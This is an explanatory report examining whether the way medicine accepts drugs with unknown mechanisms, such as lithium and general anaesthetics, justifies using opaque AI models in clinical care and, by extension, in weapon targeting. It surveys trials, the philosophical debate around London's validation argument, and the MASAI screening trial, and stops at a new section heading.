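# Drugs with unknown mechanisms as an argument for using opaque targeting models

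## How drugs are prescribed without a known mechanism

A drug's mechanism is the causal process that produces its effect, from the molecule it acts on, through the change this makes in the cell, to the patient's improvement. Doctors prescribe many drugs whose full mechanism nobody knows. They rely instead on empirical validation, meaning measured results that show, without reference to mechanism, that a treatment works well enough for a stated use. Lithium, a treatment for bipolar disorder, is the standard example, and general anaesthetics are another.

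People now use this practice as a premise in debates about artificial intelligence. Many AI systems produce accurate outputs in ways that people cannot follow, and some ethicists hold that thorough testing can justify medical systems of this kind. One of them, Alex John London, uses lithium as an example. The general claim, which this report calls the validation argument, is that sufficient empirical validation justifies use even when the mechanism is unknown. Some philosophers have extended the comparison with drugs to weapons. How far it extends depends on what doctors, regulators and trialists do when they accept a drug that they cannot explain. Lithium is a useful case because its record is long and rather untidy.

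### Lithium

*Lithium salts in the treatment of psychotic excitement* (Cade, 1949) reported that lithium salts calmed patients with mania, the state of extreme energy and agitation that alternates with depression in bipolar disorder. John Cade, an Australian psychiatrist, suspected that an unknown substance in the body poisoned the mentally ill and might appear in their urine. This theory led him to inject guinea pigs with lithium urate, a soluble salt of uric acid. When they became sedated, he tried lithium on patients. According to *Is There Justification to Treat Neurodegenerative Disorders by Repurposing Drugs?*, symptoms ceased or eased in all ten of his manic patients, while patients with schizophrenia or depression did not improve.

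In *At 75 Years, Is Lithium the Gold Standard in Bipolar Disorder?*, Belmaker (2025) calls the discovery of lithium as a treatment for mania "a comedy of errors." He writes that Cade's ideas about uric acid and mania were false, and that his injections cause painful abdominal ulcers, which would make any rodent move less. Cade later forbade the drug in his hospital. Meanwhile, cardiologists had begun recommending lithium chloride to heart patients as a substitute for table salt, and a wave of fatal poisonings followed.

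Improvement in ten patients without a comparison group could not settle whether lithium worked, since manic episodes also end on their own. The Danish psychiatrist Mogens Schou thought the early reports were not rigorous enough and designed a trial that was partly open and partly randomised against placebo. In *My journey with lithium*, Schou recalls that he rolled a die to allocate patients to lithium or placebo and measured the lithium in their blood, but never saw them, while his colleagues treated and observed them. Schou, Juel-Nielsen and colleagues published the results in 1954 in *The Treatment of Manic Psychoses by the Administration of Lithium Salts*. *Psychotropic Medication of Acute Episodes of Mood Disorders* describes this as the first placebo-controlled double-blind trial in psychopharmacology, and credits controlled studies of the early 1970s with the evidence that lithium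 also prevents relapse.

According to Belmaker, the British psychiatrist Barry Blackwell attacked Schou's later work on prevention, and such criticism delayed lithium's use in Britain and America. The United States approved lithium in 1970, the fiftieth country to do so according to *The history of lithium therapy*. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines there, still described lithium's mechanism as unknown, in a one-sentence entry under "Mechanism of Action" in the drug's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*.

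Researchers have proposed several hypotheses for how lithium works, and three have dominated. The first concerned cyclic AMP, a molecule that relays signals inside cells. In the 1980s, Belmaker and his laboratory showed that lithium at ordinary doses blocked the cyclic AMP response to adrenaline in bipolar patients. But the related effect in rat brain tissue depended heavily on how much magnesium was in the medium, and no one has developed a better drug that targets this pathway.

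The second hypothesis is that lithium works by depleting inositol, a substance used in signalling. Lithium inhibits an enzyme that cells need to replenish inositol. Overactive neurons should run short first, which would explain why lithium calms overactive parts of the brain and has little effect on the rest. If this fully explained how lithium works, another compound that inhibits the same enzyme should act like lithium. One such compound, ebselen, does lower brain inositol, but in 2020 Belmaker's laboratory found that it failed to reproduce lithium's effects in key behavioural tests. The third hypothesis is that lithium works by inhibiting GSK-3, an enzyme involved in metabolism, gene expression and cell death. Lithium inhibits it directly, but at about 2.1 millimoles per litre, well above the blood levels that doctors aim for, so the inhibition may have more to do with poisoning than with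 treatment.

Recent reviews disagree about how lithium works. Sakrajda and Rybakowski (2025), in *The Mechanisms of Lithium Action*, survey old and new candidates, from cell signalling to the immune system and biological rhythms, and conclude that the therapeutic mechanisms are still not fully explained. *Reconceptualizing bipolar disorder through an integrative biological lens* treats inhibition of GSK-3 as one of the key mechanisms. *Lithium in Bipolar Disorder* puts more weight on several converging actions inside the cell than on any single target. Belmaker would not teach students any of these as the answer. He points out that each generation of researchers has found lithium acting on whatever biochemical system was then in fashion. He has strong opinions, but he has less reason than most to be dismissive, since his own laboratory produced evidence for two of the theories he now doubts.

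Researchers agree that lithium has these effects on cells, but they have not settled which of them, if any, steadies a patient's mood.

Lithium's rank among treatments is also in dispute. The expert consensus in *Clinical use of lithium salts* describes it as the standard and most extensively evaluated treatment for bipolar disorder, but Belmaker denies that it is better than competing drugs. In BALANCE, a trial that many psychiatrists cite in lithium's favour, 41% of patients on lithium stayed free of episodes, against 31% on valproate, an epilepsy drug. Belmaker finds this difference barely significant and too small to determine which drug to prescribe, though he accepts that lithium beats placebo. A drug with an unknown mechanism can therefore be well validated against placebo without being well validated against other drugs.

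### Managing a drug that nobody can explain

Lithium is dangerous in overdose, and the margin is thin. For acute mania the FDA guidance sets a target of 0.8 to 1.2 milliequivalents of lithium per litre of blood serum; toxicity begins at about 1.5. Above 3, patients may progress to seizures, coma and irreversible brain damage. There is no antidote. Doctors work inside this margin by means of a routine that makes no use of the missing mechanism:

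- Before treatment they check kidney function, thyroid function, blood salts, other medicines and, where it applies, pregnancy. They avoid lithium altogether in patients with severe kidney impairment.
- They start with a low dose and measure the blood level after three days, twelve hours after the last dose, then regularly until the patient is stable. They measure again after any change of dose or of other medicines.
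- They watch the patient as well as the number, because some people show signs of poisoning at levels inside the normal range.
- If signs of toxicity appear, they reduce the dose or stop. In severe poisoning, dialysis removes lithium from the blood.

Belmaker recounts that a new laboratory technique, flame spectrometry, made lithium levels easy to measure, and that Schou found by trial a target range within which the drug was safe in dogs.

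Pharmacologists understand quite well how the body handles lithium, even though they cannot explain how it affects mood. The kidneys excrete it. Diuretics make the body lose sodium, which can slow that excretion and raise the level of lithium in the blood. Ibuprofen and similar painkillers have the same result because they reduce blood flow to the kidneys. Anyone who knows this can predict that dehydration, a fever or a new prescription may turn a safe dose into a toxic one, and the FDA lists such interactions drug by drug. This understanding of the main way lithium causes harm is a large part of what keeps patients safe.

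Not knowing how lithium produces its benefit still limits doctors. According to Belmaker, they have no laboratory test to predict who will respond, no rational way to design a better compound, and no idea which abnormality lithium corrects. A psychiatrist has to try the drug on the patient and see whether it works. That is tolerable because the psychiatrist can watch the patient's response over weeks, use a blood test, and stop the drug.

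### General anaesthetics and degrees of ignorance

More than 300 million people a year receive a general anaesthetic, according to *Windows to Consciousness*. The drugs used cause the same loss of consciousness but differ widely in chemical structure and in the molecules they act on. Surgeons began using ether in 1846, before anyone had a serious theory of how it worked. Around 1900, Meyer and Overton proposed a theory linking anaesthesia to the body's fatty substances, based on evidence that an anaesthetic's potency rises with its solubility in oil. Researchers later turned to proteins, especially the channels that let charged particles through nerve cell membranes, and then to whole brain circuits.

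Some of the steps by which anaesthetics work are now fairly well established. *Neural Circuit Mechanisms of General Anaesthesia Induction* describes how propofol and several other agents strengthen the action of GABA, the brain's main inhibitory messenger, by increasing the flow of chloride into nerve cells. Ketamine instead blocks NMDA receptors, which respond to an excitatory messenger, and this leaves the cortex overexcited and cut off from the thalamus, the relay station beneath it.

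How these receptor effects produce unconsciousness is less well understood. *Therapeutic Values of General Anesthetics* states that it is unclear which molecular targets matter most for clinical anaesthesia. Many researchers look for an explanation in a breakdown of communication across the cortex and thalamus. *Loss-of-consciousness* instead gives a central role to one small area of the brainstem, where a local dose of a GABA-acting drug is enough to produce general anaesthesia. *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported* defends the more speculative view that the diverse anaesthetics share a single target in the internal scaffolding of cells.

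The term "unknown mechanism" covers very different states of knowledge. Researchers know which receptor propofol acts on but dispute the later steps. They also know several of lithium's biochemical effects but cannot say which one accounts for its therapeutic effect. When someone defends an AI system on the grounds that medicine tolerates unknown mechanisms, it is fair to ask how much of the drug's mechanism is unknown, and which part.

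### What a randomised trial establishes

When doctors cannot justify prescribing a drug by its mechanism, they have to rely on a trial. In a randomised trial, investigators allocate patients by chance to the new treatment or to a placebo or existing practice. Chance allocation tends to spread every other influence on the outcome evenly across the two groups, including age, severity, diet and influences nobody has thought of. The investigators then count an endpoint, the outcome they designed the trial to measure. If the groups differ by more than chance would readily produce, the investigators can conclude that the treatment caused the difference without knowing how.

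A trial can provide strong evidence that a treatment changed a particular endpoint, but only in patients like those enrolled, compared with the alternative tested, and over the period of the trial. The FDA observes these limits in its labeling of lithium. It accepts lithium as safe and effective in patients aged 7 to 17 because of a trial in that age group, but regards the question as open for younger children. It also notes that studies of lithium tablets included too few people over 65 to show whether they respond differently from younger patients. Finally, it cautions that rates of side effects in trials may not match those in ordinary practice, which is one reason the reporting of harm continues after approval.

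A trial's result also depends on what the drug is compared with. As Belmaker explains, the FDA requires the maker of a drug similar to existing ones to show in at least two large trials that the drug beats placebo, but not that it beats the best available treatment. A trial also doesn't show whether the drug caused any one patient's outcome. A person who stayed well on lithium in BALANCE might have stayed well on valproate, or on no drug.

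Applying a result beyond these limits usually requires some causal knowledge. Even Belmaker, a sceptic about lithium's mechanism, relies on such knowledge. There are few good trials of carbamazepine, another epilepsy drug, in bipolar disorder, but a large trial supports its close chemical derivative oxcarbazepine, and he counts that trial as evidence for carbamazepine too. He justifies this by arguing that statistics only make sense together with a biological theory of causes.

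### When a good mechanism misled

Much of the case for trusting trials over explanations comes from a disaster in cardiology. After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. People who have these extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. Certain drugs suppress the beats, so doctors reasonably inferred that the drugs would save lives and often prescribed them.

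The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested the inference. The investigators first gave 2,309 patients one or more of the drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine to see whether the extra beats subsided. Only the 1,727 patients in whom a drug had worked were then randomly assigned to receive that drug or a placebo. This design was unusually favourable to the theory, because everyone who got the real drug had already shown the effect that was supposed to protect them.

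*Preliminary report* (1989) found that patients on encainide or flecainide died more often than those on placebo. After an average of ten months, 56 of 730 patients on the drugs had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%). That is about one extra death for every 22 people treated. The risk of death was 2.5 times as high on the drugs, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 1.6 to 4.5. The investigators stopped this part of the trial. Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

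Lane and Tinker (2017) recount in *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages for Safety Pharmacology?* that moricizine did no better in a follow-up trial. D-sotalol, a drug with a different rationale, did no better either. It lengthens the time that heart muscle needs to recover between beats, which in theory should break up the circulating electrical waves behind many dangerous rhythms. In a trial called SWORD, with patients much like those in CAST, 5.0% died on d-sotalol and 3.1% on placebo.

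Defenders of the validation argument can fairly cite CAST as support. A plausible mechanism led doctors to prescribe drugs that killed patients, and the trial revealed the harm without identifying a better mechanism. Explanations for the extra deaths came later and are still tentative. Lane and Tinker mention slowed electrical conduction, late loss of blood supply to the heart muscle and a build-up of the drug.

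But the trial is equally strong evidence against a careless version of the same argument, because test results justify using a drug only if the test measured the right outcome. These drugs had been validated in the sense that they reliably suppressed the extra beats. Suppression was a surrogate endpoint, a convenient measurement that stands in for the outcome people care about, and success on it concealed the deaths the drugs caused.

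The CAST investigators wrote that they did not know whether their results applied to other patients. Cardiologists nevertheless came to avoid flecainide in people with almost any structural abnormality of the heart, which *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* criticises as an extrapolation from a narrow, high-risk group. Without a settled explanation of why the drugs killed patients, it is hard to say who else faces the same danger. Avoiding flecainide is cautious, but it may deny some patients a useful treatment.

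### Opaque models, targeting models and accuracy

An opaque model is the AI counterpart of a drug with no known mechanism. A learned model is a program trained on examples by an automatic procedure, which adjusts the program's internal numbers, often many millions of them, until its outputs fit the examples well. The model is opaque if people can observe its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. Lithium is hard to explain because it acts in living brain tissue, where researchers cannot observe most of what happens, whereas a developer can print out every number in a model and still not know why it labelled one photograph a truck and the next a tank. A model's mechanism is the causal process that produces its output. Like a drug's mechanism, it may be partly understood, so opacity too is a matter of degree.

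A targeting model is a learned model that identifies or ranks people or objects for attack. One main kind is built into a weapon and identifies targets in the images or signals from its sensors. The weapon may then strike without anyone checking that particular identification. The other main kind sorts through intelligence, such as aerial images or communications records, and gives analysts a list of suggested targets, perhaps with scores. The analysts decide what to do with the list before any attack, although they may have no way to examine the reasons behind a score.

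Testers judge such a model, like a diagnostic test, by comparing its outputs with ground truth, the independently established right answer for each case. Three measures matter most:

- Sensitivity is the share of real targets that the model flags.
- Specificity is the share of non-targets that it correctly leaves alone.
- Positive predictive value is the share of its positive results that are correct, in other words how many of the things it flags really are targets.

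The first two describe how the model treats cases whose true nature the testers already know. Someone about to act on a flag needs the third, and it depends on how common real targets are in the place where the model is working. If *p* is the proportion of real targets among everything the model examines, then

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)].

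Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model has a sensitivity and a specificity of 95% and examines 10,000 vehicles.

| | 5,000 real targets among 10,000 | 100 real targets among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Real targets flagged | 4,750 | 95 |
| Other vehicles flagged | 250 | 495 |
| Positive predictive value | 95% | 16% |

Both columns describe the same model, with the same accuracy on each kind of vehicle. When half the vehicles are military, 19 in 20 of its flags are correct, but when only one vehicle in a hundred is military, about five flags in six point at something that is not a target. A developer who tests on a set of images in which half show targets will get the left-hand figure, which is a poor guide to how often the flags will be correct on a road full of civilian traffic.

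## The argument that tested medical AI needs no explanation

Alex John London published his case for opaque medical models in 2019, and much of the later debate responds to it. He was answering people who think a doctor should not rely on a model's recommendation unless someone can explain it. Their demand comes from the way doctors consult one another. A doctor who asks a specialist for advice expects to hear which findings mattered and which medical principles support the conclusion. William Swartout, who worked on computer programs that give expert advice, wanted the same from software.

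London thinks this standard suits structural engineering much better than medicine. An engineer designing a bridge knows which features of the site and the materials matter, can quantify them, and can simulate how the structure will behave under load to within a useful margin of error. She can explain her choices to a client and say which constraints are still negotiable. Her explanations are reliable because engineers know most of the relevant causes, which doctors seldom do.

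### London's argument

London does not number his premises, but his argument comes to this:

1. Medicine's knowledge of causes is patchy. Doctors often do not know how a disease develops or how a treatment works, and they routinely act on regularities that they cannot explain.
2. Where causal knowledge is patchy, careful tests of whether something works are often better founded than the theories about why it works.
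3. Some opaque models are more accurate than models that people can follow, and testers can measure that accuracy.
4. A less accurate model harms patients through missed diagnoses and needless further tests, so anyone who prefers it must show a benefit that makes up for the harm.
5. Therefore, in medicine, accuracy shown by testing should outrank explanation, and a general rule that medical models must be explainable is unjustified.

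Lithium and aspirin both illustrate this patchy knowledge. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. London adds a less familiar example, doctors' own judgement. Patients in a clinic often differ from those in a trial in age, sex or other illnesses, so doctors adjust treatment based on experience, and an equally qualified colleague might adjust it differently. A hospital that rejects a model because it is opaque may therefore be relying instead on a doctor whose reasoning is also opaque.

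He also has plenty of examples of theories that failed. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would stop the cancer returning, until trials showed it was false. Researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, and stopped the trial early because those people developed lung cancer and died at higher rates than the comparison group. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval.

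These cases, like CAST, show that an untested theory is a poor guide, but not that an explanation is worthless once the testing is done. If two models have passed the same tests equally well, London's argument gives no reason to prefer the opaque one. Accuracy and explanation conflict only when the opaque model is more accurate, so it matters a lot how often that happens.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, has described an inherent tension between accuracy and explainability, but the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin calls this trade-off a myth. According to Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, she argues that simpler models can match deep neural networks (models built from many layers of connected units), particularly where the data are well organised and the variables mean something to people, as is common in medicine. She would keep opaque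 models out of high-stakes decisions unless someone has shown that no interpretable model can equal them. If she is right, London's conclusion matters much less in practice, though his reasoning still holds, because he objects only to giving up accuracy for the sake of explanation. Developers would have to find out whether a simpler model is accurate enough for each task by trying to build one.

London restricts his conclusion to fields where people lack knowledge of the underlying causes. The public may make a similar distinction. Hatherley and colleagues cite a citizens' jury study in which participants were less inclined to favor interpretability over accuracy in healthcare than in other settings. Anyone who applies the argument to another field therefore has to show that the field resembles medicine in the relevant way.

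### The pneumonia model and the asthmatics

Critics of opaque models often cite a study by Rich Caruana and colleagues, who compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die. A neural network was the most accurate, but it gave patients with asthma a lower risk than the general population. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment brought their death rate down. A hospital that used the scores to assign intensive care would have withheld it from people who were surviving because of it. Caruana's group preferred a less accurate but transparent model, in which they could manually correct the weight given to asthma.

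London denies that the network was biased. Asthmatics were less likely to die given the care that hospitals normally provided, and the network predicted this correctly. It would be a mistake to use that prediction to judge who would die without the care. Hospitals could properly use the same scores to find patients who are likely to die despite standard treatment and may need more. London proposes stating exactly which decision a model is for, validating it for that decision, and forbidding all other uses.

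He even thinks a readable model can make this mistake more tempting, because people take a plausible association for a cause. One model that predicted hospital readmission linked a negative cocaine test to a higher chance of return, but knowing this does not tell a doctor what to change.

London is right about what went wrong, but ordinary accuracy testing would not have caught it. Other records from the same hospitals would contain the same pattern, so the network would have scored well on them. A trial of the actual decision would reveal the problem, but asthmatics might die in it. It would be much better for someone who knows hospital practice to notice beforehand that asthma lowers the risk score and recognize the danger. Inspecting a model to find out what to test is a more modest use of explanation than demanding a reason for every output, and London's argument gives no grounds for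 rejecting it.

As in CAST, the danger lay in using good evidence about one question to answer another.

### London's conditions for use

London does not propose that hospitals install any model with a good score. He attaches conditions, which regulators and developers would have to put into practice:

1. A named task. Regulators limit the model to specific tasks for which testers have shown it to be accurate, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions, and discourage likely uses that nobody has tested.
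2. Several data sets. Developers check that the data suit the decision, test the model on data sets that reflect the variety of places where people will use it, and look for the limits beyond which its accuracy breaks down.
3. A prospective trial against standard care. Before deployment, investigators compare the model with the comparator, meaning the existing practice, and measure outcomes that matter to patients. "Prospective" means that they enrol patients first and then follow them, instead of relying on old records. If people already do the same task, the investigators measure how accurate and reliable the people are too.
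4. Continuing audit. After deployment, someone keeps checking the model's performance and reassesses its accuracy as clinical practice changes.

These requirements are demanding, and a developer who has only tested a model on one set of stored images has not fully met any of them. Anyone who cites London for the view that a high accuracy score is enough omits these requirements, which are the part of his argument meant to protect patients.

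### Accuracy and benefit

Hatherley and colleagues accept that the comparison with drugs is a powerful reply to anyone who wants to ban opaque models from medicine altogether. But they argue that London is too quick to infer that an accurate model will benefit patients. A diagnostic model helps patients only if doctors act well on its output, and doctors treat that output differently from their own judgement or a colleague's advice.

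People often reject an algorithm after seeing it make even a minor mistake, although they would do better to follow it. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. It is most common among experts in the relevant field, and more common when users find the algorithm opaque. Doctors may also want something other than maximum accuracy. In one interview study, some pathologists wanted software only to point out suspicious areas of an image, which they would then assess themselves.

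A less accurate model that doctors understand could therefore help more patients than a more accurate one they ignore. London's critics reply that a blanket preference for accuracy may also be "a lethal prejudice", the phrase he had used for a blanket preference for simpler models.

London's conditions answer most of this objection. A prospective trial that measures patients' outcomes also captures how the doctors react, since their reactions affect the outcomes. If patients do better with the readable model, London has to recommend it. He can no longer use accuracy as shorthand for everything a patient needs, but his official position never depended on that. His critics show that readable models could produce better outcomes, but not how often they do. They also note that there was little evidence that even very accurate medical systems benefited patients. This criticism was fair when they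 made it, but the breast screening trial described below has since improved the evidence.

### Aspirin stays the same

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms* (2021), Durán and Jongsma argued that a doctor can be justified in believing the results of a reliable opaque model without being able to see how it works, although people still have to deliberate about what to do with the results. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues replied in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (2021) that aspirin's mechanism is a natural fact and stays constant, whereas how an algorithm works depends on us, and many algorithms change as they receive new information.

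A developer can make a model as constant as a drug by freezing it before release. This does not make the model safe, as one of their own examples shows. Suppose a model reliably judges how serious a patient's cancer is, and has learned that people in one postal district, near a toxic factory, tend to have severe forms. When a scan is doubtful, the model rightly leans towards a severe diagnosis for them. Five years later the factory has closed and the extra risk has gone, but the model still leans the same way, and some patients have unnecessary surgery.

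The district in this story has changed, but the model need not have. Drugs can also become less effective because their surroundings change, for instance when bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic whose chemistry has stayed the same. A constant mechanism is thus less of a safeguard than it sounds, and London's demand for continuing audit applies to both drugs and models.

The harder problem is that auditors may not notice the needless operations. If a surgeon removes a tumour that would never have caused trouble, the patient recovers and the operation looks like a success. Véliz and colleagues conclude that only randomised trials can reveal such overtreatment. London requires a trial before deployment, but the factory closes afterwards. His conditions would be stronger if he specified when investigators must repeat the trial.

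The other difference is that people make algorithms, which matters for reasons that have little to do with reliability. A model that recommends chemotherapy may embody a judgement about how much pain an extra year of life is worth. If the model is opaque, neither doctor nor patient can find that judgement, and an accuracy test will not expose it because it is not an error. People can also redesign an algorithm, so a hospital can ask a developer whether a more transparent model would do, which is not an option with lithium. Ignorance about a drug is easier to excuse because it may persist after decades of serious research, as it has with lithium, whereas ignorance about a model may persist only because nobody asked for a simpler one.

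Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues (2022) take a middle position in *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. Citrus fruit protected sailors from scurvy long before anyone knew why, and it would have been absurd to withhold it until someone found out. Pierce and colleagues argue that accuracy is usually enough to justify acting for today's patient, but that explanation matters for future patients because medicine improves by learning about causes. They accept unexplained accuracy only as long as research into causes continues. Lithium fits this argument fairly well, since doctors can use it but have no rational way to improve on it.

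### What a doctor can tell a patient

The philosopher Berman Chan argues against the comparison with lithium. He holds that doctors owe patients effective and respectful care, which requires being able to explain a diagnosis or a recommendation. Patients who get answers are more likely to accept bad news and to continue a treatment with unpleasant side effects. They also need reasons in order to choose between treatments.

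A psychiatrist who prescribes lithium can meet this obligation. She does not know how the drug steadies mood, but she knows that her patient's mood is unstable, who took part in the trials, and how often the treatment worked. She can tell the patient which of these facts led her to choose it. If an opaque model selects the treatment, she cannot say which facts about the patient led to the choice. Chan would still allow her to use the model when the patient's situation is dire, or when she can confirm its suggestion independently, as a writer can with a spellchecker's corrections.

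In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch illustrate the difficulty with an imaginary patient called Mary. A highly accurate model recommends removing both her breasts and predicts that the treatment she would prefer is unlikely to succeed. Her doctor can describe the side effects of each option but cannot tell her why the model ranks surgery so far ahead. They say that a doctor prescribing an unexplained drug can usually tell the patient basic facts about the trial participants and the results. A model may combine hundreds of variables in a pattern that no one would understand even if it could be extracted.

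Part of this objection is weak. If a model meets London's conditions, Mary's doctor can also tell her who took part in its trial, how often it was right and where it failed. On these points, the doctor knows roughly as much about the model as a psychiatrist knows about lithium.

The stronger part concerns who makes the choice. A psychiatrist can state her reasons for prescribing lithium, although the drug itself is opaque. In Mary's case the decision is opaque, because the model has taken the psychiatrist's place. Doctors accept unexplained drugs, but that is no evidence that they accept unexplained prescribing. London would reply that doctors' judgements are opaque too. That is true up to a point, but Mary can question a doctor, object to a reason and offer a new fact, and the doctor can change her mind.

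Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, names the two sides of this dispute. On the Validation View, a clinician is justified in using an opaque system's output if the system has passed the standards for the safety and reliability of drugs and devices. On the Explanation View, she must also receive an explanation that enables her to understand why the system produced that output. Holm defends the Explanation View but accepts that validation alone may sometimes be enough. He argues that an explanation is needed when doctor and patient are supposed to decide together, because the patient cannot weigh a recommendation against her own values without knowing the reasons for it.

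This makes the need for explanation depend on the patient's role in the decision. It gives little reason to demand an explanation when software sorts thousands of routine scans for radiologists. It would also need a further argument to apply to decisions in which the person affected has no say.

### Whether explanations help

Even if explanations are desirable, doctors may not be able to get good ones. The usual tool is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces from the opaque model's behaviour. For a scan, this may be a heat map of the areas that most influenced the output. The map doesn't show what about those areas mattered, and a doctor is likely to assume it was whatever she finds suspicious there. Rudin argues that such explanations must be wrong to some degree, because an explanation completely faithful to the model would be equal to the model, and nobody would need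 the original.

*In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2025) goes further and argues that explanations can do harm, because people find it hard not to read them as statements about causes. A doctor may then trust a model because its explanation matches her beliefs, or dismiss a good model because the explanation conflicts with what she knows. The paper would base trust on rigorous validation and on studies of how a model affects the decisions that doctors and patients make together.

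Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025) disagree in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*. They point to an experiment in which radiologists looked for lesions in chest X-rays using an AI system. The radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when they saw the system's output with a map of the areas that influenced it than when they saw the output alone. With the map, they were also more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong, which is what one would want from an explanation.

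The same paper acknowledges that the rest of the evidence is mixed. In other experiments, explanations made people more likely to accept automated advice uncritically, or made the human and the machine perform worse together. One explanation method produced reassuring explanations for untrained models. The paper concludes that post-hoc explanations are useful but no "silver bullet".

The two 2025 papers are closer than their titles suggest. Both address how explanations affect doctors' decisions, which researchers can measure. If explanations are justified because they make radiologists more accurate, then an explanation tool is one more component to validate, and the case for it depends on the results. This will not satisfy a patient like Mary, who wants the true reason for a recommendation and gains nothing from a persuasive substitute.

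### A drug or a diagnostic test

Most of these models are classifiers that take in a scan or a medical record and produce a label or a score. This makes them more like diagnostic tests than drugs. The frequent references to aspirin and lithium obscure this similarity.

A drug changes the patient's body, so a trial that compares patients' outcomes covers every step between swallowing the pill and getting better, including the steps nobody understands. A diagnostic test only supplies information, and any benefit depends on what people do with it. Testers usually compare its results with ground truth, which gives its sensitivity and specificity but does not show whether patients live longer. A claim that a model has been validated like a drug is therefore worth checking, because the study may have counted only correct labels and not outcomes.

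Medicine also treats ignorance about how tests work differently from ignorance about how drugs work. Bjerring and Busch consider a doctor who relies on a new blood test without knowing how it works. Some specialist or researcher usually does know and could explain it if necessary, but there may be no such person for an opaque model. The long history of unexplained drugs is therefore rather weak evidence about whether doctors should accept unexplained tests.

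Tests depend on clear labels, too. Pierce and colleagues report that a review of models that predict acute kidney injury, a rapid loss of kidney function, found 44 different definitions of the condition. Most of the models nominally used the same international definition, but most versions of it left out urine output, its strongest indicator of how patients will fare. Even "patient weight" could mean measured, estimated or ideal weight. Two developers could therefore both report high accuracy while predicting different things. This is much less of a problem in trials that count deaths, because researchers can more easily agree on what to count.

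Comparing a model with a drug is fair when investigators test the model together with everything that follows from its output, so that they measure its effect on patients. They have now done this on a large scale in breast cancer screening.

### The MASAI trial

In traditional screening, two breast radiologists read each woman's mammograms, and breast radiologists are in short supply, according to Lund University. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether AI could take over part of the work without leaving more cancers undetected. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

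Between April 2021 and December 2022, the investigators randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's screening programme to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. A commercial system scored the mammograms in the AI group from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains that one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The system also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, without giving reasons.

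The main endpoint was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. This is a good choice because it counts the cancers that matter most to a woman whom screening has wrongly reassured. The trial had a non-inferiority design, meaning it was designed to show that the new method was not worse than the old one by more than a stated margin of 20%.

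| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The trial met its goal because the upper limit was below 1.20. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so they do not show that AI reduces them, despite AusDoc's headline. AI produced a statistically significant gain in sensitivity with no loss of specificity. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that, in earlier results from the same trial, radiologists had 44% less reading to do and screening found 29% more cancers.

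MASAI is the best case for London's argument because its results count as evidence without anyone having to explain a risk score. The investigators tested a specified task against standard care and followed the women to an outcome that matters. The trial meets two of London's conditions less fully, because it took place in one country's screening programme and cannot replace an audit of how the system performs in later years.

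It also leaves open the worry about overtreatment. The published figures imply that AI-supported screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for double reading, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. The next screening might have caught some of the additional cancers in time, and others might never have caused harm, but these results don't show how many were of each kind.

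The setting also limited the harm from errors. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial did not test what happens when people act on the software's output alone. By the formula for positive predictive value, only about three in ten of the women whom AI-supported screening flagged had cancer. This is acceptable because a flag leads to further examination, which can clear the other seven before anyone treats them. Doctors later diagnosed cancers that the screening had missed, and the investigators could not have calculated sensitivity without counting them.

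## The same argument applied to weapons

The software in the MASAI trial could benefit the women whose scans it read, whereas a targeting model isn't meant to help the people it is used on. Two philosophers, Vincent Müller and Thomas Simpson, have nevertheless argued that governments should license autonomous weapons much as they license medicines, instead of banning them. They made the comparison in *Killer Robots* (2014), a Blavatnik School of Government policy memo timed for a United Nations meeting about such weapons.

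A drug company tests a new drug, and a regulator such as the FDA then licenses it. If a doctor prescribes the drug according to the guidelines and the patient suffers a side effect, Müller and Simpson hold neither the doctor nor the company responsible, unless the company designed or made the drug badly or failed to give a warning. They hold the regulator responsible for ensuring that the drug does good overall. They divide responsibility for an autonomous weapon in the same way, among its engineers, the soldiers who use it and the government that licenses it.

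In the medical debate, London (2019) used the comparison with drugs in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* to argue that doctors may use treatments they cannot explain. Müller and Simpson use it to argue that some harm is acceptable, since a regulator may license a product knowing that it will injure a few people. Anyone who wants to use an opaque targeting model because it tested well needs both claims, and either could be true without the other.

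### Tolerance levels

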